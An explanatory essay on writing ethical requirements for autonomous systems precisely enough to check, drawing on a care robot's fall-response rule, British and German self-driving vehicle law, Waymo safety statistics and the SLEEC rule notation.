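# Checkable ethical specifications for regulating autonomous systems

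## Machine ethics, regulation and what makes a requirement checkable

An autonomous system is a machine or program, such as a self-driving car or care robot, that chooses and carries out actions without a person directing each one. Machine ethics is the study of how to make such systems follow moral norms, and how to show that they do. The field is young, and Dennis and Slavkovik give a practical reason in *Machines That Know Right And Cannot Do Wrong* (2018). Earlier machines that could hurt people, such as industrial robots and automated trains, worked in spaces closed to everyone except trained staff. Those that shared space with the public, such as pool cleaners, were too weak to do harm. Self-driving cars can hurt people and also operate in public spaces.

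A checkable ethical specification states what a system must or must not do, precisely enough that a proof, a test or a recorded log can show whether the system complied. It is most useful to regulators, standards drafters and auditors, because they have to judge machines they did not build and often cannot take apart.

### From a principle to a checkable requirement

A care robot's instructions might include "respect the user's autonomy". Almost everybody would agree with that requirement, but no inspector could fail a robot on it. The instructions could instead specify that when a user has fallen, is responsive and refuses help, the robot must not call for help within one minute. Anyone with a stopwatch could check whether a robot had broken that rule.

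The one-minute rule comes from work on ALMI, a prototype robot that helps a person with mild cognitive and physical impairments at home. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) describes how a drafting group gets from the principle to the rule. The group first chooses a proxy, something observable that stands for the abstract value. For autonomy, the proxy was assent. The group then matches the proxy to something the robot can sense, in this case a spoken answer picked up by voice recognition. Finally, it builds a rule on that reading, with a trigger (a person on the floor), an action (calling emergency support), a time limit, and a condition that overrides the usual duty to call. An early version treated any lack of assent as a refusal, which would have left an unconscious person on the floor, so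 the revised rule also depends on whether the user responds at all.

The resulting rule is checkable because each term in it refers to an event or a reading that a log can record with a timestamp. If the log shows a fall at 10:00:00, a "no" at 10:00:15 and a call at 10:00:40, two inspectors will agree that the robot broke the rule, even if they disagree about the value of autonomy.

A rule this precise can still fail to protect autonomy. A user may say no out of confusion or embarrassment, and a robot that obeys has followed the rule but arguably failed the user. The one-minute limit also does not follow from the idea of autonomy. The drafters shortened a longer ban so that it would not block a call about a fire. After the minute, the rule neither requires nor forbids a call, which is itself a significant moral decision. The vaguer instruction is no better on these points, because a robot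 built to "respect autonomy" embodies the same choices without anyone having written them down. Somebody should still ask who made the choices and whether the people affected accept them.

### Proof, testing and validation

A formal specification is a requirement written in a language with an exact mathematical meaning, so that a computer can work out what follows from it. Verification means showing that a system meets its specification. Validation means confirming that the specification matches what the people affected by it want. The embarrassed user is a problem for validation, because the robot does exactly what the rule requires and so would pass verification.

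Formal verification, the strictest kind of check, is a mathematical proof that a model of the system meets a formal specification. The most popular method is model checking, which automatically searches every possible run of the model for one that breaks the specification. Such a counterexample can be more useful to an engineer than a pass. Calinescu and colleagues work through a design in which the robot finishes its current task before it turns to an emergency. The software finds a run in which the user falls while the robot is fetching ingredients for a meal. The robot takes three minutes to abandon the errand and two more to call for help, which exceeds the four-minute limit.

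Testing puts the real system, or a simulation of it, through selected situations. It cannot cover every run, but it can include the sensors, motors and people that a model leaves out. These omissions can matter a good deal. Dennis and Slavkovik describe a study of a robot designed to intercept a person heading into danger. The researchers modelled the robot on a five-by-five grid and calculated how often a rescue would succeed. The mathematics was correct, but the results differed greatly from those of experiments, largely because the modelled environment was unlike the laboratory. An auditor who receives a proof therefore needs to know what was in the model as well as what the proof established.

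### Where a specification could enter regulation

Regulation of a dangerous product tends to form a chain. A statute sets a general duty, detailed rules and technical standards specify what it requires, an authority approves the product before sale, a regulator monitors it in use, and investigators look into accidents. Great Britain's scheme for self-driving vehicles is a convenient example because the government is still assembling it. The central test in its statute, the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, is whether a vehicle can travel autonomously, and do so safely and legally. "Autonomously", according to the government's explanatory notes, *Commentary on provisions of Act* (2024), means that equipment controls the vehicle and no individual needs to control or monitor it. The Act leaves much of the operational detail to secondary legislation, and a briefing by the law firm CMS, *UK government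 consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026), puts full implementation in the second half of 2027.

The middle column of the table follows the Act and *Automated vehicles* (2026), the government's June 2026 consultation on safety principles. The right-hand column shows how a checkable specification could be used at each link.

| Link | British self-driving scheme | Possible use of a specification |
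|---|---|---|
| Statute | Duty to drive safely and legally | Oblige makers to meet a specification, and name who may write and amend it |
| Detailed rules | Statement of safety principles, in draft | Turn a principle into rules with triggers, limits and exceptions |
| Standards | UN regulation on automated driving systems, awaiting adoption at the time of the consultation | Fix a common notation and common test methods |
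| Approval before sale | Type approval of the design, then authorisation for self-driving use | Give the manufacturer a fixed target for proofs and tests |
| Monitoring in use | Powers to monitor safety data, and a yearly assessment of the fleet | Run the same rules over logs from the road |
| Investigation | Statutory inspectors, whose task is to find causes and not to assign blame | Show which rule the vehicle broke, and when |

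Type approval is an authority's decision that a vehicle design meets the technical rules for sale. Under the UN regulation, it would cover the manufacturer as well as the vehicle. The manufacturer would have to run a safety management system and submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. That evidence could include a proof or a set of test results.

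The draft principles show how wide the gap between two links is. Under the Act, vehicles should be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. The government reports in *Automated vehicles* that its call for evidence produced no clear definition of the phrase, and that members of the public in its workshops often found it somewhat ambiguous. It chose to describe behaviours instead: vehicle control, dealing with hazards, obeying traffic rules, interacting with other road users and adapting to road conditions. Testers can observe behaviours, but "anticipates hazards" is still closer to "respect the user's autonomy" than to the one-minute rule, and someone still has to specify which hazards, how early, and what counts as a reaction.

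There is a case for leaving part of a specification open. Driving examiners already judge people under broad headings, and two British agencies have adapted the examiners' framework for automated vehicles. A trained examiner's verdict is also a procedure, although its error rate is harder to establish.

### Machines that reason about ethics

"Ethical machine" can mean a machine that reasons about right and wrong, or a machine whose behaviour meets an ethical specification. People who confuse the two tend to conclude that regulation must wait until somebody has built an artificial conscience. A classification by the philosopher James Moor helps to separate the two meanings. He first published it in 2006 and restated it in 2009, in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, as follows.

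- Ethical impact agents have effects that matter morally, whether or not anyone intended them. Even a digital watch qualifies if it gets its owner to appointments on time.
- Implicit ethical agents have ethical considerations built into their design. A cash machine pays out the right amount, and a cockpit device warns the pilot that the ground is near.
- Explicit ethical agents identify and process ethical information about varied situations, and can work out a reasonable resolution when principles conflict.
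- Full ethical agents, such as normal adult humans, also have consciousness, intentionality and free will.

Moor wanted researchers to aim for explicit agents, which would act from ethics and not merely according to it, and thought that stopping at implicit agents was settling for too little. A regulator need not share that aim. A bank inspector can check that a cash machine pays out the sum it debits without asking whether it has a concept of honesty. The one-minute rule applies in the same way to a robot that follows a fixed script and to one that weighs autonomy against welfare. Dennis and Slavkovik, by contrast, think implicit agents are clearly better, because developers can evaluate the moral choices while building the machine and give assurances about them. They reserve explicit agents for settings too unpredictable or complex for that.

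Moor's scheme has a further drawback for regulators. As Dyrkolbotn, Pedersen and Slavkovik (2018) point out in *On the distinction between implicit and explicit ethical agency*, telling an implicit agent from an explicit one requires examining the machine's internal logic, which is hard or impossible in complex, opaque software. They propose judging the machine from outside, against a concrete set of expectations rather than an ethical theory. On their account, an implicit agent meets an expectation because it cannot violate it. Observers can predict an explicit agent's behaviour better with a theory of ethical action than with any rival theory, but they cannot guarantee that the agent will always act as the theory predicts.

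This is awkward for checkable specifications, because if a car can break a traffic rule to avoid a serious accident, we should not want a guarantee that it will never break the rule. Dyrkolbotn and colleagues argue that verification should show that the car always takes certain considerations into account, and that the law should move from product liability, which treats a failure as a defect, towards a standard of due care. They are probably right that no drafter will foresee every justified breach. But drafters can write the foreseeable ones into the rule as exceptions, and for the rest a regulator can estimate how often cars depart from the rule and review the reasons. The regulator loses certainty in those cases but still has an outside check whose error can be measured.

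### Origins of the proposal

The link between verifying machine ethics and regulating it took shape at a seminar held from 29 May to 3 June 2016 at Schloss Dagstuhl, a retreat for computer scientists in Germany. The seminar's page, *Engineering Moral Agents* (Schloss Dagstuhl, 2016), lists 26 participants, including Moor, from fields including robotics, law and political science. The organisers considered most earlier work exploratory and speculative. Their agenda added formal verifiability and regulatory structures to the older questions about moral agency and the formalisation of ethical theories.

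*Engineering Moral Machines*, which Fisher, List and colleagues wrote after the event they organised, compares two ways of building a moral machine. Engineers can constrain its actions with explicit rules, or they can train it on examples of moral decisions. Rules allow formal verification, at least in principle. Training needs no complete moral theory, but the trained system may be unable to explain its choices. The organisers noted that regulators had not yet settled what makes an autonomous system safe to deploy. They also regretted that few machine-learning researchers attended, an absence that matters more now that so much of an autonomous system is learned.

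In the closing discussion, Kai Spiekermann of the London School of Economics pointed out that nobody expects human beings to have a complete moral code. They agree on clear cases and argue about the rest. His point bears on the common objection that nobody can write ethics down as rules. Spiekermann concluded that builders might aim for machines that can reason and justify their choices. Regulators can draw the more modest lesson that a specification may cover the clear cases and leave out the disputed ones.

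*Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (Charisi, Dennis and colleagues, 2017), a position paper by nine philosophers and engineers that grew out of the seminar, made the connection with law explicit. It discussed specification and verification in light of what future legislation might require. Charisi and colleagues reasoned that people have their own motives for behaving well, whereas a machine's motives come from its designers, its users and society's regulators. Each group needs a different kind of assurance. Designers need techniques that show where a prototype still has faults. Users need to know what the system can do and that it keeps to norms they accept, and trusting it too much is as dangerous as trusting it too little. Regulators, whom the paper groups with insurers, need confidence in the system and a clear view of who is liable.

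Charisi and colleagues also considered what form an ethical requirement should take, and found no obvious winner among three candidates:

- Formal or legal rules, of which the one-minute rule would be an instance. They support proof and give a clear ground for sanctions, but they reach only as far as the drafters' foresight.
- Example scenarios that test specific ethical choices, such as a fallen user who says no and another who does not answer. Lay people can discuss these easily. They settle little about the cases in between.
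- A statistical envelope, meaning bounds within which behaviour must stay over a large and possibly random set of test cases. For a care robot this might be a ceiling on the share of simulated falls in which it overrides a refusal. An envelope suits learned software, though it cannot show whether any single act was right.

Nothing prevents a regulator from using all of them on one machine.

The paper described full formal verification as unrealistic for complete, complex systems. It suggested proving properties of the core parts and stating openly how far the verification went. It also called for a machine's ethics to be coded in a form that a regulator could read, and for an on-board recorder, the "ethical black box", for accident investigators. According to a footnote, the standards against which a regulator would check such code did not yet exist. The paper reported no experiments, and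 the legislation it considered was still hypothetical; the British Act came seven years later. Dagstuhl held related seminars in 2019 and 2023. Work on the notation behind the care-robot rule has continued, most recently in *The SLEEC Framework for Normative Requirements Engineering* (Ribeiro, Calinescu and Cavalcanti, 2026), written for a formal-methods conference in May 2026.

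## Sorting the ethical requirements found in law by how they can be checked

A drafter usually starts from text that a legislature or ministry has already published, and rarely from an ethical theory. The drafter then has to work out which phrases in that text an inspector could apply to a real machine. Two texts on self-driving vehicles are examples. Britain's draft statement of safety principles, from June 2026, is broad and mostly describes good driving. Section 1e of the German Road Traffic Act, in force since July 2021, is much narrower and includes a rule on how a vehicle may choose between human lives.

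### The ten British draft principles

It helps to sort phrases rather than whole principles, because a single principle often mixes several kinds of requirement. A phrase can fall into one of four groups:

- **Rule.** The log of one journey can show a breach, such as driving above the speed limit.
- **Statistics.** A breach shows up only across many journeys or tests, as with a collision rate.
- **After definition.** The phrase points to something observable, but two inspectors would draw the line in different places. "Safe margins" is an example.
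- **Not at present.** Even with an agreed definition, an inspector would lack the data or a method.

The table sorts the principles in *Automated vehicles* by their main demand. The government has not classified them this way, and some placements are debatable.

| Principle | Main group | What an inspector could check | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Traffic law and Highway Code | Rule | Speed, signs, markings, roadworks, diversions | When a breach is justified |
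| 2. Control of the vehicle | After definition | Braking, swerving and lane position against set limits | What "smoothly" means in an emergency |
| 3. Hazards | After definition | Reaction time to a listed hazard | Which hazards, and how early |
| 4. Road and weather | After definition | Speed and following distance in rain or fog | The size of "safe margins" |
| 5. Predictability | Not at present, apart from signalling | Whether the vehicle signals in time | Whether other people understand its behaviour |
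| 6. Safety for all | Statistics, after deployment | Casualty rates for each group of road users | The meaning of "disproportionate", and what to do before deployment |
| 7. Vulnerable road users | After definition | Speed and distance when passing people | The meaning of "considerate" |
| 8. Emergency services | Rule | Stopping, and staying stopped, on a recognised signal | Which signals, and from whom |
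| 9. Design limits | Rule | No self-driving outside the stated roads, speeds and weather | Whether the vehicle notices a limit approaching |
| 10. Local conditions | Statistics | Whether comparison data match British places and drivers | Where to find data on attentive, law-abiding drivers |

In nine of the principles, the explanation begins "This includes", which leaves the list open, so a vehicle could satisfy every listed item and still not meet the principle. Only the principle on design limits uses "This means", which closes the list. All ten use "should", and the Secretary of State for Transport must have "particular regard" to them when judging whether a vehicle can travel safely. A failed check would count against a vehicle without automatically barring it from the road.

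Most of the drafting work lies in the entries that still need to be defined. For hazards, *Automated vehicles* reports that respondents to the government's 2025 call for evidence wanted vehicles to respond in less than 1.6 seconds, the time that courts consider reasonable for a human driver to perceive a danger and respond. A drafter could turn that into a rule that a vehicle must start to brake or steer within 1.6 seconds when a pedestrian steps into the road within 30 metres. Testers could check this on a track. Somebody would still have to justify the 30 metres and explain why a machine with faster reactions should get as much time as a person.

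Predictability is harder to check than the timing of an indicator, which an inspector can measure, because "behaving in a way other road users understand" depends on how other people interpret the vehicle's behaviour. Researchers could show recordings to drivers and pedestrians, stop the film early and ask what the vehicle will do next. Regulators could then check the requirement statistically, once they had agreed on the method and a pass mark.

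### Numbers and explanations that the government left out

One respondent to the call for evidence and one member of the public at a workshop suggested a numerical standard, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, or performance as good as that of the safest few per cent of them. The government decided against this, and *Automated vehicles* gives its reasons. Proving that a vehicle meets such a standard would take a lot of evidence, but no self-driving fleet yet operates at scale in Great Britain, and pilots will be too small to give statistically significant results in the short to medium term. A fair benchmark is hard to set because risk varies by type of road, official records miss some collisions, and problems with some police forces' data make local comparisons unreliable. Casualty figures would also come too late for the minister to use when deciding whether to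 authorise a vehicle.

These are good reasons not to make a casualty rate a condition of authorisation, but they are much weaker against other numerical limits. Testers can check a limit on reaction time or passing distance before the vehicle is authorised, without a fleet or police records.

The transport technology association ITS UK (2025) asked for numbers of this kind in its submission to the call for evidence. It wanted each developer's safety case to compare the vehicle's reaction time and hazard response with those of top human drivers, and every manufacturer to be measured against the same benchmark. In its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026), ITS UK supports the draft as a sensible foundation but argues that it needs "clear definitions, objective metrics and practical evidence requirements". The highways body CIHT wanted a more demanding standard, in line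 with Vision Zero, the goal of eliminating road deaths and serious injuries. ITS UK's request is more useful to an inspector, because raising the standard would not by itself make it easier to check.

The consultation closed on 9 September 2026, and the government appears not to have published a response by early December. The insurance brokers' association BIBA (2026) expects the final statement to go before Parliament for approval in 2027.

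The draft also leaves out explainability, the ability to show why a vehicle acted as it did. The Department for Transport's *Statement of Safety Principles call for evidence* described it in 2025 as central to regulating AI safety, but still a developing area of research. The department expected explanations to help accident investigators and the regulator of vehicles in use, so it preferred to deal with explainability elsewhere in the framework. Of the 61 respondents to a question about this and two other omissions, 61 per cent agreed with the department and 26 per cent disagreed. Some objectors thought that the public would not trust vehicles whose behaviour nobody could explain, and that the omission could weaken ethical oversight of safety decisions.

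The government's position is reasonable for behaviour that testers can observe from outside, but it is incomplete where compliance depends on the reason for an action. The department accepts that drivers should sometimes break a rule, for example to let an ambulance pass. A vehicle that crosses a solid line to make way for an ambulance may move in exactly the same way as one that misreads the line as the ambulance approaches. To tell the two apart, the inspector needs a record of what the software detected and why the vehicle moved.

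### How many miles a statistical check needs

A short calculation supports the government's worry about sample size. If deaths occur independently at a constant rate of r per mile, the chance of seeing none in n miles is e^(−rn). The 95 per cent upper bound on r is the rate at which the chance of seeing no deaths is 5 per cent, so e^(−rn) = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives rn ≈ 2.996, or r ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

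*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, RAND Corporation, 2016) calculates how far self-driving cars must drive to show that they have a lower death rate than human drivers. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles in 2013. To show a lower rate with 95 per cent confidence, a fleet must drive about 275 million miles without a death, or about 435 million miles with one. Britain had about five deaths per billion vehicle miles in 2023, so a fleet there would have to drive about 600 million miles without a death.

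The British consultation cites the 56.7 million miles that Waymo, the American robotaxi company, had driven without a human at the wheel by January 2025. Even if nobody had died, that distance could rule out only rates above about 5.3 deaths per 100 million miles, nearly five times the American rate. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles up to June 2026, just short of the 275 million, and its fleet has presumably passed that mark since.

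That calculation assumes no deaths, so it does not settle the question. Waymo's public figures put deaths and serious injuries in one category. According to Humanoid Liability's *Waymo 2025 incident tracker*, a Tesla travelling at about 95 mph hit several stopped vehicles in San Francisco in January 2025, including an empty Waymo at a red light, and one person died. The Waymo was not at fault, but the national death rate also includes crashes in which one of the drivers was not at fault, so an analyst who leaves such cases out of Waymo's record must also leave them out of the benchmark. The units also differ, since the national rate counts people killed and Waymo counts its own vehicles involved in crashes.

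Injuries are more common than deaths, so a difference in injury rates can be detected sooner. Waymo reports 95 per cent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than an average human driver would have over the same distance. That is about three crashes where the benchmark predicts 58, a difference far too large to be due to chance. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, from the American insurers' research institute IIHS, reports a similar pattern, with 81 per cent fewer injury crashes over about 50 million driverless miles. The institute is not entirely independent of Waymo, since Waymo's page quotes the institute's chief research officer under the heading of research partners.

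The average driver is also the wrong comparison for Britain, whose standard is the careful and competent driver. Under principle 10, comparison data should represent people who are unimpaired, undistracted and obedient to traffic rules. Waymo explains that it cannot publish a crash rate for such drivers because nobody knows how many miles people drive under those conditions. Simulation partly addresses this problem, and Waymo uses it to test its software against a model of an attentive, unimpaired driver.

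An inspector needs to check both a fleet's injury record and its compliance with specific rules, because a fleet with a good injury record can still break a plain rule. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reported that Waymo had paused driverless freeway rides across the United States after repeated incidents in construction zones brought in California's regulators. Later in November the company recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. According to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026), they had entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. In Britain these faults would fall under principles 1 and 8. Waymo's injury comparison was poorly suited to finding them because its human benchmark excludes freeways and a car can ignore a police officer without injuring anyone.

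### Human life first, and no weighing of people

The German government drafted the *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* to move driverless vehicles from trials into regular operation. Section 1e of the resulting law requires these vehicles to have an accident-avoidance system designed to prevent and reduce harm. If harm to one legally protected interest or another is unavoidable, the system must consider the importance of each, with human life ranked highest. If danger to one human life or another is unavoidable, the system may not apply any further weighting based on personal characteristics.

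The wording closely follows the work of an ethics commission appointed by the German transport ministry. The commission published 20 rules in June 2017. It wanted vehicles to accept damage to property or animals if that would prevent injury to people, and it prohibited any distinction by age, sex, or physical or mental constitution in an unavoidable accident.

Where some harm is unavoidable, the statute's priority of life requires the vehicle to choose the path with the lowest risk to life and to consider property only to break a tie. Without that condition, the rule would forbid driving altogether, since every journey carries some risk to life. A drafter should add a tolerance, so that a one-in-a-billion difference in risk to life does not justify demolishing a shopfront. Inspectors can then search simulations for a counterexample, such as a run in which the vehicle hit a person although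 it could have hit a parked car at no greater risk to anyone's life.

The ban on weighting can become an invariance property, a requirement that changing certain inputs must leave the output unchanged. Write a scene as (x, a). Here x covers the traffic situation, including the road, the speeds, and everyone's position and movement, and a lists the personal characteristics of the people in it. Write π(x, a) for the action that the vehicle takes. The requirement is then:

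For every x in which danger to human life is unavoidable, and for all a and a′, π(x, a) = π(x, a′).

Testers can check this with paired simulations. They build a dangerous scene, then copy it and change one characteristic, for example replacing a young man on the left with an old man of the same height who walks the same path. They run both versions with the same random numbers, so that simulated sensor noise cannot cause a difference, and compare the vehicle's two paths. A pair whose paths differ by more than a small tolerance is a counterexample. If 3,000 randomly chosen pairs produce no counterexamples, the rule of three gives 95 per cent confidence that fewer than one such pair in 1,000 would differ. Testers can run this many simulations easily, whereas measuring road death rates takes hundreds of millions of miles of driving, but the result applies only to scenes like those they sampled.

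An inspector cannot detect a breach of this rule from the log of a single journey, because the log does not show what the vehicle would have done if somebody else had been standing there. To find out, the inspector has to rerun the software. A legislature that adopts such a rule should therefore give the regulator access to the software or to a faithful simulator.

The result also depends on which part of the vehicle testers examine. Many planning programs receive only labelled boxes, such as "pedestrian, 12 metres ahead". If the label omits age and sex, the planner passes without testing. But the cameras and recognition software may still detect some people less reliably than others. Respondents to the British call for evidence worried about children, because of their height, and about wheelchair users and people with darker skin. Detecting a child late is probably not "weighting" in the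 German sense, but it could easily increase the risk to one group. Paired tests should therefore start from simulated camera images as well as the planner's input.

The property leaves open the moral question of whether a vehicle that can hit either one person or three may steer towards the one. The number of people in its path is not a personal characteristic of any of them, so section 1e does not seem to forbid this. The commission was more hesitant. It forbade offsetting victims against one another but thought that general programming to reduce the number of injuries might be justifiable, and its members did not fully agree. The difficulty stems from a 2006 ruling by Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, which invalidated a power to shoot down hijacked airliners, reasoning that the state may not use the innocent people on board as a means of saving others.

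The best argument for counting lives is that manufacturers write the software before anyone knows who will be standing where, and at that stage a policy of fewer deaths lowers nearly everybody's risk. The law already allocates risks to life in advance elsewhere, for example in the criteria for allocating donor organs. But the person the car turns towards may have been safe until it turned, and never agreed to the policy. A drafter could let numbers count only among people already in danger, and forbid steering into anyone else. That is close to the commission's view that those who create the risks of traffic must not sacrifice people not involved. If the specification did not address this, the choice would fall to a manufacturer's programmers.

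### Where particular care ends and equal treatment begins

Under British principle 7, vehicles should be considerate around "children, older adults and disabled people more at risk". That means treating people differently by age and disability, which the German rule forbids. The two are compatible if vehicles take extra care around these groups while they can still avoid endangering anyone, and give no weight to age or disability once they cannot. A British specification that included both rules would have to state when to switch from one to the other.

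It could, for instance, define danger as unavoidable when every path still open to the vehicle carries more than a 1 per cent chance of killing somebody. But the vehicle's software estimates that chance, so the regulator would have to approve how it does so as well as the threshold. The vehicle's behaviour would also change abruptly at the threshold. A car passing between a child and an adult might give the child an extra half metre when the risk is 0.9 per cent, but no extra room when it is 1.1 per cent.

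A car's earlier choices can also shift risk from one group of people to another. A car that keeps well away from a playground drives closer to the opposite pavement, and if a tyre then bursts, the people on that pavement are in greater danger. A paired test of only the last second would miss this, because the car took the extra care earlier. A drafter could run paired tests over the whole approach and limit how much risk the extra care may shift onto other people.

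Some of the conflict disappears if extra care depends on what the sensors can measure, such as erratic movement, slow walking or the lack of a vehicle body around the person. One version of principle 7 in *Automated vehicles* refers to "vulnerable road users", while the version in the draft statement refers to "those most at risk in the event of a collision". The second is easier to apply because it is about physical danger rather than membership of a category.

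It does not remove the conflict completely, because an 80-year-old is more likely than a 30-year-old to die in the same collision. Under principle 6, a vehicle should "seek to minimise the potential for harm" when a risk arises. If its injury model includes age, it would tend to steer towards the younger person in a forced choice, because that person is more likely to survive. That might reduce expected deaths, but it would break the German rule. The British draft does not address this case. The simplest solution is to leave age out of any injury estimate used in a forced choice and accept the loss of accuracy.

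### Sharing risk among road users

Ordinary driving constantly distributes small risks among road users, while forced choices between lives are rare. A car that gives a cyclist more room while overtaking, for example, moves closer to oncoming traffic. Principle 6 covers this with the phrase "avoiding any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users", which could mean several things.

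Here q is a group's casualty rate with automated vehicles divided by its rate without them, and Q is the same ratio for all road users together. In this invented example, two towns introduce automated vehicles and the amount of travel stays the same. Casualties among car occupants fall from 20 to 8 in both towns. Casualties among cyclists rise from 10 to 11 in Town A and fall from 10 to 9 in Town B. The 20 per cent tolerance in the table is also invented.

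| Reading | Formula | Town A | Town B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No group is worse off | q ≤ 1 | Fail | Pass |
| No group is much worse off | q ≤ 1.2 | Pass | Pass |
| Every group shares in the improvement | q ≤ 1.2 × Q | Fail | Fail |

Taken literally, the draft permits a proportionate increase, which best fits the middle reading. But the government also writes that better road safety overall should not come at the expense of any group, which is the first reading. The government should choose one reading before a manufacturer has to prove compliance. It would also need to decide how to measure travel, since the number of cycling casualties is hard to interpret without knowing how far people cycle.

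Waymo's figures would pass under all three readings if its human benchmark represents traffic without automated vehicles. Injury crashes were 82 per cent lower overall, 93 per cent lower for pedestrians, 86 per cent lower for cyclists and 82 per cent lower for motorcyclists. But these figures group people by how they travel, so an inspector could not use them to check the effect on children or disabled people. The motorcycle industry association MCIA asked the government to also require data on near misses, detection reliability and response times, partly to prevent manufacturers from transferring risk to vulnerable road users. In the call for evidence, 85 per cent of those who answered supported a principle on equality and fairness, but none of the organisations that responded was listed as a disability group.

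*An ethical trajectory planning algorithm for autonomous vehicles* (2023), by Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp of the Technical University of Munich, describes software that considers how risk is shared among people when it plans a vehicle's path. The software generates many possible paths and estimates each person's risk on each path by multiplying the probability of a collision by the likely harm. It then scores the paths by total risk, inequality of risk between people, the risk to whoever is worst off, and who is responsible for the danger. It rules out paths that exceed a maximum acceptable risk if a better one exists. The harm estimate depends on physical factors such as speed and mass, and on whether the person is protected by a vehicle.

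The Munich researchers ran the planner through 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios. Compared with a planner that protected only its own passengers, it reduced the risk to people outside the car and somewhat increased the risk to passengers. The results show that a vehicle can follow an explicit policy on sharing risk in varied traffic, but they cannot show that the policy is right, because the researchers chose the weights.

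Giving equality too much weight can make the software choose a path that leaves one person worse off and helps nobody. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection. Take a simplified score that adds total risk to the difference between two people's risks. A path that gives them risks of 1 and 3 scores 4 + 2 = 6, and a path that gives both a risk of 3 scores 6 + 0 = 6. With slightly more weight on equality, the software would choose the second path. A regulator could guard against this with a separate rule that the vehicle may never choose a path if another is safer for someone and no more dangerous for anyone else.

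Later work has looked at where the numbers might come from. In another 2023 paper, the Munich group treated the cap on risk as a trade-off between safety and mobility, modelled on the risk-benefit analysis used for new medicines. In a representative German survey for *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* (2024), Krügel and Uhl asked people to position a self-driving car in various traffic situations. Participants were willing to accept some risk themselves for the benefit of other road users, and did not simply minimise the chance of a collision. Such a survey gives a legislature a better starting point for setting the weights than an engineer's default settings, though it does not give anyone the authority to set them.

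### The objection that this is safety and not ethics

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins, in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* (2019), challenge machine ethicists to say why anyone should build machines that reason morally. They argue that if the purpose is to stop machines from hurting people, the subject is safety, and being safe does not make a machine moral. Similarly, some respondents to the British call for evidence considered the proposed fairness principle irrelevant to road safety.

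The objection is right about much of the British draft. Its requirements on vehicle control, hazards, weather and design limits matter mainly because people get hurt when vehicles handle these things badly, and calling the requirements ethical does not make them easier to check.

The rules about distribution, by contrast, can distinguish between two fleets that hurt the same number of people, for example when one shifts risk from car passengers to cyclists. Concern for safety alone would not lead anyone to write these rules or the care robot's one-minute rule. The German ban on weighting may even lead to more deaths, since a vehicle that used age to predict survival might save more people. The one-minute rule allows a delay in getting help to someone who has fallen, for the sake of that person's autonomy.

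In *Making moral machines* (2021), Formosa and Ryan reply to van Wynsberghe and Robbins and defend the development of machines with moral skills. A regulator can leave that dispute open, as with Moor's categories. Little disagreement would remain if "safety" were broadened to include a fair distribution of risk. Whether the requirements were called safety or ethics, an inspector would check casualty figures for each group as well as in total, and use paired tests to examine choices that a crash record cannot reveal.

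## Writing an ethical norm as a formal rule and finding conflicts between rules

Two requirements may contradict each other even if an inspector could check each one separately. People who read a long list of requirements often miss such conflicts, particularly those that depend on timing. Software can search for conflicts if drafters write every requirement as a formal specification. One of the most developed languages for ethical requirements is SLEEC, named after the social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms it covers.

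### From capabilities to rules

Drafters start with what the machine can sense and do, because a rule can refer only to those things. For ALMI, the care robot with the one-minute rule, prospective users and carers at an Alzheimer's centre in Barcelona helped choose two tasks: helping someone cook a pasta dish, and calling for help after a fall or in a fire. Calinescu and colleagues divide the robot's capabilities into events and measures. Events, such as HumanOnFloor, SmokeDetectorAlarm and CallEmergencySupport, happen at an instant. Measures, such as userOccupied and humanAssents, are values the robot can read whenever it needs to.

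The drafters then choose the principles that matter for these tasks, which often changes the list of capabilities. A camera that detects falls raises privacy concerns, so the group may remove it. A robot with a duty of care towards someone who has fallen needs a way to contact somebody, so the group may have to add a phone line. The ALMI researchers added humanAssents only after consulting published ethical frameworks. If the group finds no workable combination of capabilities and rules, the project stops. Calinescu and colleagues regard that as a good outcome when the alternative is a robot that violates people's norms.

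Each principle then needs a proxy. In ALMI, assent stands for autonomy, and a mealtime reminder is one way to put beneficence, the duty to do good, into practice. The choice of proxy should be justified as carefully as the rule itself, because no later step can detect a bad one. For example, if a user says yes after the robot has asked five times, the software will count that as assent even if the user felt pressured.

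The drafters can now write the rules. ALMI's first version had three:

| Rule | Trigger | Response | Exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | MealTime | InformUser within 10 minutes | If userOccupied, RemindLater instead |
| R2 | SmokeDetectorAlarm | CallEmergencySupport within 2 minutes | None |
| R3 | HumanOnFloor | CallEmergencySupport within 4 minutes | If not humanAssents, no CallEmergencySupport for 4 minutes |

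### What a rule means

In the SLEEC language, R2 reads "when SmokeDetectorAlarm then CallEmergencySupport within 2 minutes". "When" introduces the event that triggers the rule, and a drafter can add a condition on measures. "Then" introduces the response, and "within" sets its deadline. An "unless" clause adds an exception, called a defeater. If the defeater's condition holds, it replaces the response, or cancels it if the clause names no other response. An "otherwise" clause gives a fallback for a missed deadline.

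If a rule has several defeaters, the last one whose condition holds applies. *Specification, Validation and Verification of Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Requirements* (Getir Yaman, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a firefighting drone that must sound an alarm when its camera starts. If a person is nearby, the drone must fly home instead, because a loud alarm would be antisocial. If the temperature is above 35°C, the rule requires nothing, because a probable fire outweighs the concern about filming bystanders. If a person is nearby and the temperature is 40°C, both conditions hold, and the temperature defeater applies because it comes last.

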